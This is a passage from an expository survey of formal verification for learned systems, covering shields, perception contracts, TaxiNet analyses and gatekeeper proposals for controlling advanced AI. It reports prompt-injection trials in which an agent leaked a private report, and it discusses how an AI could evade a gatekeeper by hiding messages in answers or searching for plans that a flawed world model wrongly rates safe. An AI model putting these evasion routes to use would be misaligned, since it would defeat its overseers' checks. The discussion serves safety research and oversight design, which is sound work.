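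Shields can also be built from uncertain or learned models. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build shields for environments where the probability of each event is known only to lie within a range. The shield guarantees safety with a chosen probability, even if the true values are the worst in the range, and it allows every strategy that is safe in this sense. If the ranges are estimated from samples, they are correct only with high probability. Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis*, presents a robot that builds its shield as it moves through a crowd, using a trained predictor of where pedestrians will walk. Its guarantee is also statistical, and it depends on how well the predictor's measured errors represent its future errors.

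A system can also check for errors in its model by comparing what happens with what the model predicts, as in Fulton and Platzer's *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018). If the two disagree, the agent stops pursuing its task and tries to return to conditions that the model describes. This is sensible, but the safety proof applies only while the model matches reality, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent will return.

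### Safe and useless

The braking theorem holds for a car that never moves, and also for the car that lurched to a halt 15 centimetres from the obstacle. The guard makes a bad network safe but doesn't improve it, and only the fallback's performance is guaranteed. That is enough for sorting, because Bubble Sort eventually finishes the job, but a fallback that only stops the car or refuses the call leaves the task undone.

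Shivakumar and colleagues saw this in their trials. Under attack, a Qwen model sent out the private report in 15 of 20 runs without a guard and in none with one. But the attack also diverted the model from the real task, which it completed in only 5 of 20 runs, with or without the guard.

A guard can also block actions that would have been harmless. This can happen even with a shield proven to interfere as little as possible, because the proof covers only comparisons with shields that use the same model. Better engineering reduces this unnecessary interference. If the guard in the braking example decided every 0.1 seconds, it could allow full acceleration at 42.8 metres instead of 54.35. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) describes a car whose normal controller brakes gently for comfort, while its safety controller can brake at full force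 and so can wait longer before intervening.

The guard can help an agent correct a refused call. Sankar and colleagues had Lean search for small changes that would make a call acceptable, such as sending a refund to the original payment method instead of another. Lean found such a change, and proved that the rules allow it, for 88 of the 252 refusals that different arguments could fix. The median search took 2 milliseconds. The researchers ran these searches after the tests, so they don't know how much the changes would have helped the agents.

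### Harm that no single action reveals

Ten small payments may each be acceptable even if their total is not. A guard that checks one payment at a time will miss this. Limits on total use and rules about earlier events can catch it, but only if someone has thought of the pattern beforehand. The guard must also be able to determine what each action does, which isn't possible for some tools. LeanGuard blocks general shell commands because a single command can do almost anything on a computer.

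An agent can do harm without using a tool, by misleading a customer or a patient in what it writes, and LeanGuard doesn't examine the text of replies. In customer service and travel, attacks of this kind still succeeded in 30.2% of guarded runs, compared with 41.0% of unguarded ones. In the medical tests, direct attacks that aimed to distort a diagnosis or make the agent ignore an allergy were among those that still succeeded 21–37% of the time.

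The verification company Foretellix raised a broader doubt in *Formal verification of really-complex systems* (2017). A reader asked whether engineers could separate verified "fortresses of safety" from the lower-quality code around them. Foretellix didn't believe in this approach, because a system built entirely from verified modules can still have terrible bugs, and recommended testing the whole system as well. A guard's theorem partly answers this doubt because it covers the whole system, but only for the unsafe states that somebody has defined. Distance and speed are enough to define these states for a car near an obstacle. Nobody has a comparable formula for a misleading diagnosis, so a guard has no condition to check.

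## Networks as sensors: perception without a written specification

The guard in the braking example checks an exact condition, but that condition includes the distance to the obstacle. If a neural network estimates that distance from camera images, the guarantee no longer holds for every network. If the network estimates 100 metres when the obstacle is 10 metres away, the guard approves actions that lead to a crash.

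The proof therefore needs an assumption about the network. In *Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks*, Christakis, Eniser and colleagues found the same need in Racetrack, a simple driving game in which a network sets a vehicle's acceleration. When they allowed any output from the network, their program analyser could not prove that the vehicle avoids a crash. Once a second tool worked out which outputs the network could actually produce, the analyser verified most starting positions on their example map.

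That worked because Racetrack's network receives the vehicle's position and speed, a few numbers with known meanings. A perception network receives pictures, which in the aircraft system described below have 360 × 200 pixels with three colour values each, or 216,000 numbers. Nobody can write a formula over such numbers that is true exactly when the picture shows a pedestrian, or when the aircraft is 2 metres left of the centreline. The same position also produces many different pictures, depending on the light, the weather and the camera.

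*NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) calls this missing mathematical link between position and image a central challenge in verifying vision-based landing. The requirement "the estimate is within 0.5 metres of the true position" is clear, but it compares the network's output with the true position, which is outside the network. Without the link, a network verifier has no statement to prove.

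### A network that always answers zero

Engineers can state a robustness property without any such link. For example, *VeriX* (2022) searches taxiway photographs for pixels that can all vary by up to 5% without moving the estimated position by more than an acceptable amount.

A network that outputs "0 metres from the centreline" for every picture is perfectly robust, but it is wrong whenever the aircraft is off the centreline. A new photograph taken in rain is also unlikely to be within 5% of any that engineers have checked.

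Some researchers build a model of the camera. Santa Cruz and Shoukry base theirs on the geometry of perspective and express it as extra network layers in front of the controller. The landing problem then becomes a set of robustness questions that existing verifiers can handle. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) replaces the camera with a network that generates artificial runway images, and checks whether a taxiing Cessna stays on the runway and moves towards its centre.

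Proofs of this kind cover only the images the camera model can produce. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) objects that geometric models leave out effects such as reflected laser pulses, and that nobody has settled whether generated images can stand in for the real environment.

### Metres and numbers between 0 and 1

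A milder version of the problem affects networks without cameras. The steering network for the car in a crosswind uses two position readings. Networks learn best from inputs on a standard scale, so the software first converts each reading from the range −4 to 4 metres to a number between 0 and 1, by adding 4 and dividing by 8. The theorem about the car describes the readings in metres, but the network verifier works only with the converted numbers.

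*Vehicle*, by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, uses the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect the two. Theorem provers can reason about the conversion but struggle with networks of more than a few hundred units. Network verifiers can handle much larger networks but not arbitrary conversion code. Engineers have usually written the requirement three times, for training, for the network verifier and for the theorem prover, and judged informally that the versions agree.

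The tool Vehicle lets them write it once, in metres, and translates it. For readings within 3.25 metres of the centre, the contract ψ keeps the network's output y, plus twice the current reading, minus the previous one, between −1.25 and 1.25. Let p and q be the converted readings, so the current reading is 8p − 4 and the previous one 8q − 4. The limits of −3.25 and 3.25 become 0.09375 and 0.90625, and the requirement becomes

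2.75 < y + 16p − 8q < 5.25.

Vehicle uses the network verifier Marabou to check separately whether any permitted input makes the middle expression 2.75 or less, and whether any makes it 5.25 or more. If neither is possible, the network satisfies ψ.

Small mismatches in scaling matter. Suppose the software in the car maps the range −5 to 5 metres onto the same scale. A car 3 metres off centre then produces the input 0.8, which means 2.4 metres in the verified scale. The proof about the network is still correct, but the network steers as if the car were in the wrong position.

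Vehicle can close this gap because the conversion is a known formula. When a network works from images, the step from position to input depends on the camera, the daylight and the state of the road, and nobody can give Vehicle a formula for those.

### What the theorem prover takes on trust

In their 2026 paper on compositional verification, Daggitt and colleagues connect Vehicle to four theorem provers: Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. They proved the car theorem in each, with different tools responsible for different parts:

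| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The trained network satisfies ψ. | Marabou's answer to Vehicle's questions |
| Any controller that satisfies ψ keeps the car on the road. | A proof that the theorem prover checks |
| Both claims use the same ψ. | Vehicle's translation, which nobody has verified |
| Readings are within 0.25 of the true position, and the wind changes by at most 1 per step. | Nothing in the proof, which assumes both |

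The theorem prover has no access to the network's weights. In Rocq and Imandra, the network is a function with hidden contents, and an axiom states that it satisfies ψ. In Isabelle/HOL, ψ is a named assumption, so it doesn't become an axiom for every other theorem. The Agda and Rocq versions can also check a fingerprint of the network file to detect whether someone has replaced the network since Marabou examined it. But Marabou's answer comes without a proof that the theorem prover can check, so a bug in Marabou or Vehicle could make the axiom false. Daggitt and colleagues hope to import certificates from network verifiers later.

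The larger example is a device that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. The network receives the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and returns a dose. The theorem is that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however long treatment lasts. The contract requires the current concentration plus the peak added by the new dose not to exceed the limit. If the limit is 40 units and the concentration is 25, the new dose may add at most 15 at its peak.

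This is enough if each dose comes after the previous one has peaked. The concentration left from earlier doses is then falling, so the total can't exceed the concentration at the time of the new dose plus that dose's peak. The same argument applies to every later dose. The Rocq proof takes about 1,200 lines, and Marabou verified a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units.

A network that never prescribes anything also satisfies the contract, so the theorem doesn't show that the treatment works. The theorem relies on a simple model that treats the body as one volume of blood. It also assumes perfect measurement, because the network receives the concentration that this model calculates.

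### Within half a metre

The 0.25 in the car theorem is an assumption about a sensor. When the sensor is a camera and a neural network that interprets its images, this kind of assumption is called a perception contract. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes two requirements for such a contract. The contract must allow every estimate that the real perception system can produce in the relevant part of the environment, and the whole system must stay safe whichever allowed estimate it receives.

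The steering proof, in which all the deviations must add up to less than 3, shows how to choose the numbers. If the camera is accurate only to 0.5 metres instead of 0.25, reading errors account for 1.5 of that total and wind for 1, so the steering network's own deviation must stay below 0.5 instead of 1.25, for readings up to 3.5 metres from the centre. Once the camera's error reaches two thirds of a metre, this proof fails however well the network steers.

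A computer can also work out such requirements. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) uses the controller and a model of the aircraft, without the camera or its network, to calculate the weakest assumption that guarantees safety. Any perception system that meets this assumption is safe to connect, while others can cause a safety violation.

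Proving that a real network meets the assumption is infeasible, they say, because nobody can model the sensor and the environment precisely. They suggest using a monitor to check the estimates while the system runs. The full assumption compares estimates with true positions, which the aircraft may have no other way to measure, so they also derive a stricter version that uses only the estimates. Since the estimates determine the controller's commands, the monitor can use a model of the aircraft to reject sequences of estimates that might steer it off the taxiway. This works only as well as the model describes the aircraft.

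No guard can recover information that the sensor never captured. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) proves that a safe guard can accept every acceptable case only if its observations distinguish all situations that need opposite decisions. If an empty road and a road with a pedestrian look identical in fog, then to be safe, a guard that receives only the image must stop the car in both cases.

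### Three thousand frames without a failure

Engineers can support a perception contract with tests if they can measure the true values another way. Suppose they compare the network's estimates with surveyed positions on 3,000 independently chosen frames, and every estimate is within 0.5 metres. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, all 3,000 estimates would pass only about 5% of the time, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the network fails on at most about 0.1% of frames.

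A 0.1% chance of failure per frame gives no useful bound over 1,000 frames, which may take the car less than a minute to drive. The chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the individual chances, which is 1,000 × 0.1% = 100%. Assuming that failures are independent would lower the bound only to 63%, and that assumption is doubtful because low sun that spoils one frame will probably spoil the next.

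The remedy is to test whole drives. Engineers record 3,000 drives of 1,000 frames each and count a drive as a failure if any of its estimates is off by more than 0.5 metres. If none fails, they can say with the same confidence that at most 0.1% of drives would fail. With only 300 drives and no failures, the limit would be about 1%. This method requires the drives to be independent of each other, but not the frames within a drive.

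### The 95th of 99 errors

In conformal prediction, engineers choose a failure rate and calculate the error bound from it, rather than fixing the bound and measuring how often the network exceeds it. For a failure rate of 5%, they could record the largest error in each of 99 drives and use the 95th smallest as the bound. If the next drive comes from the same source, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the others, so it exceeds the bound with probability at most 5%.

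With N drives and a permitted failure rate α, the bound is the value at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. A 5% failure rate requires at least 19 drives. If engineers instead calculated a separate bound for each of 1,000 frames and added up the risks, each frame's failure rate could be at most 0.005%, which would require at least 19,999 drives.

The method assumes no particular distribution of errors, but it does require the drives to be exchangeable, meaning every order of the old and new drives is equally probable. Drives recorded in summer are not exchangeable with a drive in snow. A change to the controller can also break this assumption, because the car will then visit different positions and record different pictures.

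Geng and colleagues use such bounds in a conventional proof. They treat each estimate as the true value plus an error, and use the system's equations to compute every state it could reach if all errors stay within the bound. If none of these states is unsafe, the system is safe with at least the chosen probability.

A single error bound for all situations is often too loose. Camera images, for example, may blur at high speed but stay sharp at low speed. Geng and colleagues therefore divide the states into regions with separate bounds, chosen so that the errors affect the later proof as little as possible. The team first tried this in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025), on a simulated car that climbs a hill. The newer study adds a one-tenth-scale racing car that senses its surroundings with lasers. In both cases, the computed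 sets of states were much smaller than with bounds that depend only on time.

### TaxiNet

Boeing's experimental TaxiNet network has become the standard test case for this work. It uses an image from a camera on an aircraft's wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the taxiway centreline and its angle to that line. A controller then uses these estimates to steer. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

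Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, tested a 24-layer version on 11,108 images from Boeing. The average errors were 1.185 metres and 7.86 degrees. They sorted the headings into three classes and counted the network's answers:

| True heading | Images | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
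| Left | 2,101 | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 1,972 | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

The model replaces the camera and the network with a random choice that has these frequencies. When the aircraft is heading straight, for example, the estimate is "straight" with probability 4,748/7,035, or 0.675. A similar table covers position. Together, the tables imply that an aircraft exactly on course is commanded to go straight 61% of the time, turn right 27% of the time, and turn left 12% of the time.

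PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems, then calculates the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns by more than 35 degrees. The size of the network does not affect this calculation, and a 30-step analysis took less than 0.1 seconds. Accounting for the limited number of test images was much harder, and within two hours Păsăreanu and colleagues could calculate confidence intervals for only four steps.

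An additional check on the network's internal values was passed by 82% of the images. The network got the heading class right on 76% of those images, up from 70%, and the calculated risk fell. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it stops after a set number of failures. The model treats each new image as an independent draw, so the probability of five failures in a row is only about 0.02%. But a shadow or a dirty lens could spoil all five, so the very small reported probability of stopping is probably too low.

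*SAVER* (2024) samples whole runs instead of modelling individual frames. Its aircraft starts 5 metres off the centreline and taxis 100 metres with random noise added to every pixel. With 381 runs, the method can estimate the distribution of final positions to within 10 percentage points, with 99.9% confidence. The aircraft did not meet the requirement of a 90% likelihood of ending within 1 metre of the centreline.

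### Bright and dark

Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the test images are representative and that conditions don't change. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, show how much this matters. They divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network classified the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. They then calculated the risk that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline over two periods of 20 steps, when it starts on course with a probability of at least 90%:

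| Lighting | Worst-case probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| All images pooled | 0.307 |

The pooled figure is about ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. It is correct only for an aircraft whose lighting changes at random from step to step, in the same proportions as the test images.

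Watson and colleagues can also bound the risk when nobody knows the order of conditions in advance. If the risk in each period is at most ε, whatever the conditions, and each period leaves the aircraft in a state where that limit still holds, then the risk over k periods is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For ε = 0.03 and ten periods, that is 26%. But somebody has to list the possible conditions and collect images for each, and the bound doesn't cover conditions missing from the list.

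*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) measures how well an old model fits a new environment. The model gives a range for each probability instead of a single number. For instance, the TaxiNet counts put the chance of recognising a straight heading at about 66.4% to 68.6%, with 95% confidence. A model checker finds the worst risk that the ranges allow. Data from the new environment then show how likely the new probabilities are to lie within the old ranges.

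The resulting guarantee combines a confidence level with a safety rate, as in "we are 90% sure that the system is safe in at least 95% of runs". If images from another airport suggest a recognition rate near 50%, the confidence level drops sharply, a sign that engineers should not rely on the safety rate. In tests on a simulated path-following task and the hill-climbing car, the method reliably distinguished familiar environments from changed ones. These are small problems, and *VISION-SLS* (2026) reports that methods for controlling robots from images still typically sacrifice either scale or certification.

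### Does a statistical premise disqualify a proof?

*SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, gives a reason to think formal verification can include neural networks that carry no formal guarantees. It defines a formal method as one that produces something an independent tool can check, such as a derivation or a counterexample. This excludes work that is "merely rigorous, statistically principled, or mathematically presented". The survey includes conformal prediction, but only as a boundary case that a strict textbook definition would leave out.

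Păsăreanu and colleagues consider probabilistic analysis natural for these systems because camera images vary randomly and no trained network is perfectly accurate. One could add that seL4's proof also relies on evidence from outside mathematics, since only experience shows that a processor behaves as its model predicts. Using probabilities doesn't disqualify an analysis as formal verification either, since the theorems about Signal's encryption limit an attacker's chance of success instead of ruling it out.

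Engineers can test a processor at the limits of its stated operating conditions, such as a temperature range, but nobody has such a list for everything a camera might see on a street. The theorem's guarantee is also weaker than seL4's, because with a conformal bound at 5%, one drive in twenty can exceed the error limit even when every assumption holds.

It is therefore better to report two results than one. The first is an ordinary theorem that the car stays on the road if every estimate is within the bound, and a proof checker can confirm it. The second is a statistical finding about how often the estimates stay within the bound. A program can recheck the arithmetic behind this finding, but it can't confirm that next winter's drives will resemble the recorded ones. Keeping the theorem separate also helps after an accident, because investigators can still look for a false premise, as they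 could with seL4. The combined claim, that 95% of drives are safe, would not help them, because an occasional crash is consistent with it.

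## Proposals to prove what AI systems do in the world

The theorems in earlier sections each concern one car, one chip or one program. Some researchers want to use the same methods to control AI systems that are more capable than any person, and two papers describe how. In both, the AI system stays unverified, and something checks its outputs before they take effect, as a guard does. But a car's guard needs only speeds and distances, while these proposals need a definition of harm and a description of whatever part of the world the AI system might affect.

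### No proof, no action

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) starts from the fact that a sound proof checker rejects invalid proofs, however clever their author is. People could therefore demand proofs from a system they neither understand nor trust, as long as the system doesn't write the checker. The paper mentions a checker for the proof language MetaMath that takes only 300 lines of Python.

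These proposals rely mainly on proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in 1998. This is a program that comes with a proof that running it will satisfy a specification. Tegmark and Omohundro want processors to run only programs that carry valid proofs. Drones and DNA synthesisers would act only after secure hardware had checked that the action met a specification. The hardware could erase its cryptographic keys if it detected tampering.

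They apply this to a terrorist group that uses an AI system to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. The design program, the processor running it, the synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the plan could fail at any of these stages.

In Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, neural networks would discover algorithms, write programs and find proofs. They expect that the programs people deploy will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of a language model look too messy to verify.

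### A model of the world as a premise

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with three components:

- A world model describes the AI system's surroundings mathematically and predicts what would follow from each possible output.
- A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable.
- A verifier establishes that, according to the world model, the outputs meet the specification.

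Suppose an AI system plans which power stations will run tomorrow. The world model covers demand, weather and the heating of power lines. The specification allows at most a 0.1% chance that a line overheats. A proof that a plan meets this limit applies only to the power lines in the model.

Small errors in the model can add up. Suppose the model works in five-minute steps and, in every situation, its probability for any possible next event is within 0.0001 of the true one. A day has 288 steps, so the real chance of overheating can exceed the proved figure by up to 288 × 0.0001, or 2.9 percentage points. The proved limit of 0.1% then guarantees only that the real chance is at most about 3%.

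If the world model is a trained network, nobody knows that its error is below 0.0001 in every situation, and a powerful AI system may look for plans that lead to situations nobody has tested. Suppose the model wrongly rates one dangerous plan in 10,000 as safe. An operator who proposes a single dangerous plan by mistake will almost certainly be stopped. A system that tries a million dangerous plans will find about a hundred that pass, and the verifier will correctly prove that each is safe according to the model. A learned world model supplies premises, as js8's rose classifier does, so its mistakes carry over into any conclusion that relies on them.

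Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component on its own scale. World models range from level 0 to 5. At level 0 there is no explicit model, and at level 1 a trained black box serves as the simulator. Level 3 allows machine learning to help write the model but requires human experts to audit all of it. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of physical laws. Specifications range from level 0 to 7. Verifiers range from level 0 to 10, with strong guarantees starting at level 8.

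Verifiers can give less than a full proof. Nora Ammann, who worked on the related British research programme, explains the upper levels in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. At levels 6 and 7, there is a proof that a calculation approaches a correct answer if it runs for long enough. At levels 8 and 9, the verifier proves a definite limit, for example that a component has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15°C.

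The difference matters when failures are rare. Suppose a plan fails with probability 0.1%. A program that simulates it 500 times has a 61% chance of seeing no failures, and would then estimate the risk as zero. With enough runs the estimate will approach 0.1%, but the program can't calculate how close it is. A level 8 method has to count everything it hasn't examined as a possible failure. If it has proved that outcomes with a total probability of 97% are safe, it reports a risk of at most 3%, and further work can only lower this bound.

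A high grade for one of the three components doesn't make up for a low grade for another. For example, a level 1 world model is a black box, so even a perfect verifier that works from it still proves things about a black box.

### Rovers, springs and bridges

Andrew Dickson wrote one of the two most substantial critiques that Ammann answers. He mainly objects that proofs concern systems of symbols, so any guarantee will be about "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that certain internal bugs would not make the lander's software fail, but nobody had proved that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. Dickson adds that predicting physical events requires detailed data about starting conditions, which engineers usually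 lack.

Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model, but replies that a model can be vague without being wrong. A model that only puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be right even if no one knows the exact temperature. The starting conditions can also be given as ranges. The guard designed assuming weak brakes works the same way.

Ammann's example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that trained entirely in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, but simulating it as three imaginary springs worked well enough for the robot to beat most people. The robot shows that a rough model can be useful, but a safety proof would also need a certified limit on the model's error, and Ammann acknowledges that nobody had one for the springs.

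Omohundro replies that every branch of engineering already copes with a complicated world by using simplified models. Chip designers, for instance, follow rules that give strong assurance that a chip will behave as intended. He adds that bridge engineers have equations, tables of material properties and a good idea of when these apply, and that bridges rarely collapse. An AI system could design a bridge and prove that the design follows the engineers' rules, and anyone could check the proof.

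This would be useful, but those rules work partly because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to fall could search for a design that obeys every rule and exploits something the rules don't cover. Omohundro accepts that ordinary engineering practice isn't enough against powerful adversaries, and wants proofs that cover every attack within a defined class. Someone has to define that class, and an attack outside it would make one of the proof's premises false.

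### The DNA synthesiser

Dickson's second objection is that the worst threats are the hardest to model. He says predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating an entire human body in molecular detail. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that proving DNA is safe for people would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Omohundro answers that a biosafety board would draw up a whitelist of permitted DNA sequences, and the proof would show only that an AI system can't make the synthesiser produce anything else. He says that he and Tegmark never proposed a machine that works out which DNA is safe. The critics had some reason to read the proposal differently, because the 2023 paper says that design systems would not synthesise designs "unless they were provably safe for humans".

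The whitelist makes the theorem much easier. It becomes

for every request s, if the machine synthesises s, then s is on the list.

This contains no biology, so the methods that engineers use for software and chips apply to it. The board has to make the biological judgement instead, without a proof. The drawback is that the machine rejects every sequence the board hasn't considered. There are about 10⁶⁰² possible sequences of 1,000 DNA letters, so researchers who need a new one will have to wait for approval. The board must also make sure that nobody can join permitted fragments into a dangerous sequence.

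Ammann defends a more ambitious check. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, she argues, it is enough to pair each viral protein with each protein on the surface of human cells and model whether the viral protein could help the virus enter the cell. For example, 30 viral proteins and 3,000 surface proteins would make 90,000 pairs. The model needs to cover only a patch of cell membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres. The check would reject some harmless sequences, including useful gene therapies. Ammann imagines combining it with a store of antibodies against each potential threat, and concedes that this is beyond present capabilities. The guarantee would assume that the protein interactions are predicted correctly. If a trained network predicts them, the guarantee would depend on the network's accuracy on proteins that nobody has studied yet.

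### What the disagreement comes down to

Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time asking directly which threats matter and why. Ammann replies that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so other people can examine them. This is an advantage if experts can read the model, but it mostly disappears at level 1, where the assumptions are the weights of a network.

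The two sides largely agree about the weights. Ammann accepts that the weights of large AI models are intractable. She says her guarantees are not about those models, though a world model might contain small networks. Omohundro also says that the weights of transformers are intractable, so he puts gatekeepers between transformers and the world.

Other objections concern what a gatekeeper might miss:

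- **Hidden messages.** An AI system could meet the specification and still hide harmful information in its answer. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that only one answer is correct. The system can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. If 1,023 answers are acceptable, it has 1,024 options, including declining, and can convey ten bits. A system that can choose when to answer has a further way of sending information.
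- **The wrong machine.** Dickson asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one in the proof. Ammann proposes cryptographic checks that tie a proof to a particular system, but says that people would also need to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware.
- **Tools that become agents.** Tegmark and Omohundro want AI that solves precisely defined problems and has no goals of its own. Hatfield-Dodds replies that a user can ask such a tool for the best next action, pass the answer to a robot and repeat, so only a simple loop separates a tool from an agent. Omohundro takes this as a reason for machines to check proofs whatever program is giving them orders.

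Dickson also argued that AI would help too late. He expected it to get better at proving theorems, but saw little sign that it would soon build accurate models of physics or biology. By the time it could, he thought, the danger would already have arrived. Ammann expected AI assistants to help experts write models and specifications, much as they help programmers write code. Since then, AI systems have drafted both specifications and proofs in the Signal project, which supports Ammann's view for software. But a processor's instructions are much easier to describe correctly than a human cell is to model, and most of Dickson's examples were more like the cell.

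Ammann limits the claim in ways that address some of these objections. She says the approach suits fields with solid science, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She doesn't expect it to produce safe chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. She also excludes AI systems that can discover and exploit new physics.

Hatfield-Dodds responded that advocates cite closed, well-understood fields to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important. He called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. His complaint about scope is fair, because a proof about a power grid makes the grid safer but doesn't show how to control an AI system that can also talk to people.

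He also said that monitoring the system while it runs would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This argument is less convincing, since monitoring can reveal when the world model's predictions fail.

### From a trained network to Python

Tegmark hopes to avoid verifying neural networks by extracting what they have learned into ordinary code, which is easier to verify. He and Omohundro argue that networks are exceptional at learning but have no special advantage once trained, so people could then replace them with code. Either a language model would write the code directly, or another AI system would work out the trained network's algorithm using mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' inner workings.

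In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark presents an example from his work with Ziming Liu. They trained a recurrent network to add binary numbers. Such a network reads its input step by step and keeps a memory between steps. A program then analyzed the network and produced Python code for the same task. The researchers transferred this code to Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and proved that the code adds any two numbers correctly, including numbers that never appeared in training.

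The algorithm is the one children learn at school. To add 011 and 001 (3 and 1), start from the right. 1 + 1 makes 2, so write 0 and carry 1. Then 1 + 0 plus the carried 1 makes 2 again, so write 0 and carry 1. Finally, 0 + 0 plus the carried 1 makes 1, which gives 100, or 4. An invariant proves that this always works. After k digits, let A and B be the numbers formed by the digits read so far, W the number written so far and c the carry. Then

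W + 2ᵏ × c = A + B.

At the next step the algorithm reads digits a and b, writes w and carries c′, where a + b + c = w + 2c′. Both sides of the invariant grow by 2ᵏ × (a + b), so they remain equal. When the digits run out, the final carry becomes the first digit of the answer.

The theorem is about the Python code, so it doesn't depend on whether the extraction program captured the network correctly. If the program had produced code that didn't add correctly, the proof would have failed, because addition is defined independently of the network. Readable code extracted from a vision network might help people find mistakes, but they would still have no specification to prove it against.

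Tegmark called addition a toy example and promised a benchmark with a much wider range of algorithmic tasks. He also expects that most of a large language model's parameters store facts, and that researchers could separate the facts from a much smaller algorithm and verify only the algorithm. Proving the algorithm correct wouldn't show that the facts are true. If the program relied on them to decide what was safe, any proof of its safety would also have to assume they were true.

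Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning is best at, and expects neural networks to remain in use for some of them. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that an AI system may need roughly human-level intelligence before it can turn all of its own knowledge into code, so they put more hope in a separate system that can inspect every weight.

### What the British programme kept

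The largest test of these ideas was to be a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple led it at first. ARIA said the programme originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and mathematical proofs to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. ARIA wanted quantitative safety guarantees like those people expect for nuclear power and passenger aircraft.

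Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) that he had stopped choosing a team to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper because general AI models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA has since marked the part of the programme that was to develop a general-purpose gatekeeper workflow as cancelled.

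Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that £18 million meant for training AI models has gone to software tools instead. She also says that an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers has become less likely to come in time, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

The tools are meant to let many AI agents build models, specifications and proofs together. One planned component is a database that accepts a theorem only with a valid proof. Its models should be able to include neural networks, such as one that controls a machine, and it should store trained certificates like the Lyapunov functions described earlier. A specification could limit how much a plan increases the risk of harm compared with doing nothing. For example, if a grid has a 2% risk of a blackout without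 intervention, the specification might allow only plans that add at most 0.1 percentage points. Because AI will do more of the proving, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions. The programme is also funding ways to help people review them.

The first applications are in cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These systems now use the internet to send data that once travelled through dedicated wires. In 2026 ARIA invited proposals, due by 1 July, to verify the most ambitious security-critical systems that current methods can handle. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

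ARIA has kept the part of the plan that formal methods already do well and has largely given up on the gatekeeper as a way to govern AI. It gives political and practical reasons rather than mathematical ones. But a firewall can be useful without a model of society, so the new plan avoids the hardest question the critics raised.

### What NIST's theorem proves

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev. According to NIST, the proof shows that no finite set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every adversarial prompt. The theorem, in Vassilev (2025), *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, is much narrower than NIST's description.

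Vassilev considers a policy that blocks infinitely many prompts and a checker for proofs about those prompts. The theorem states that some truth about the blocked prompts has no proof that the checker accepts. In the proof, this truth has the form

every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits.

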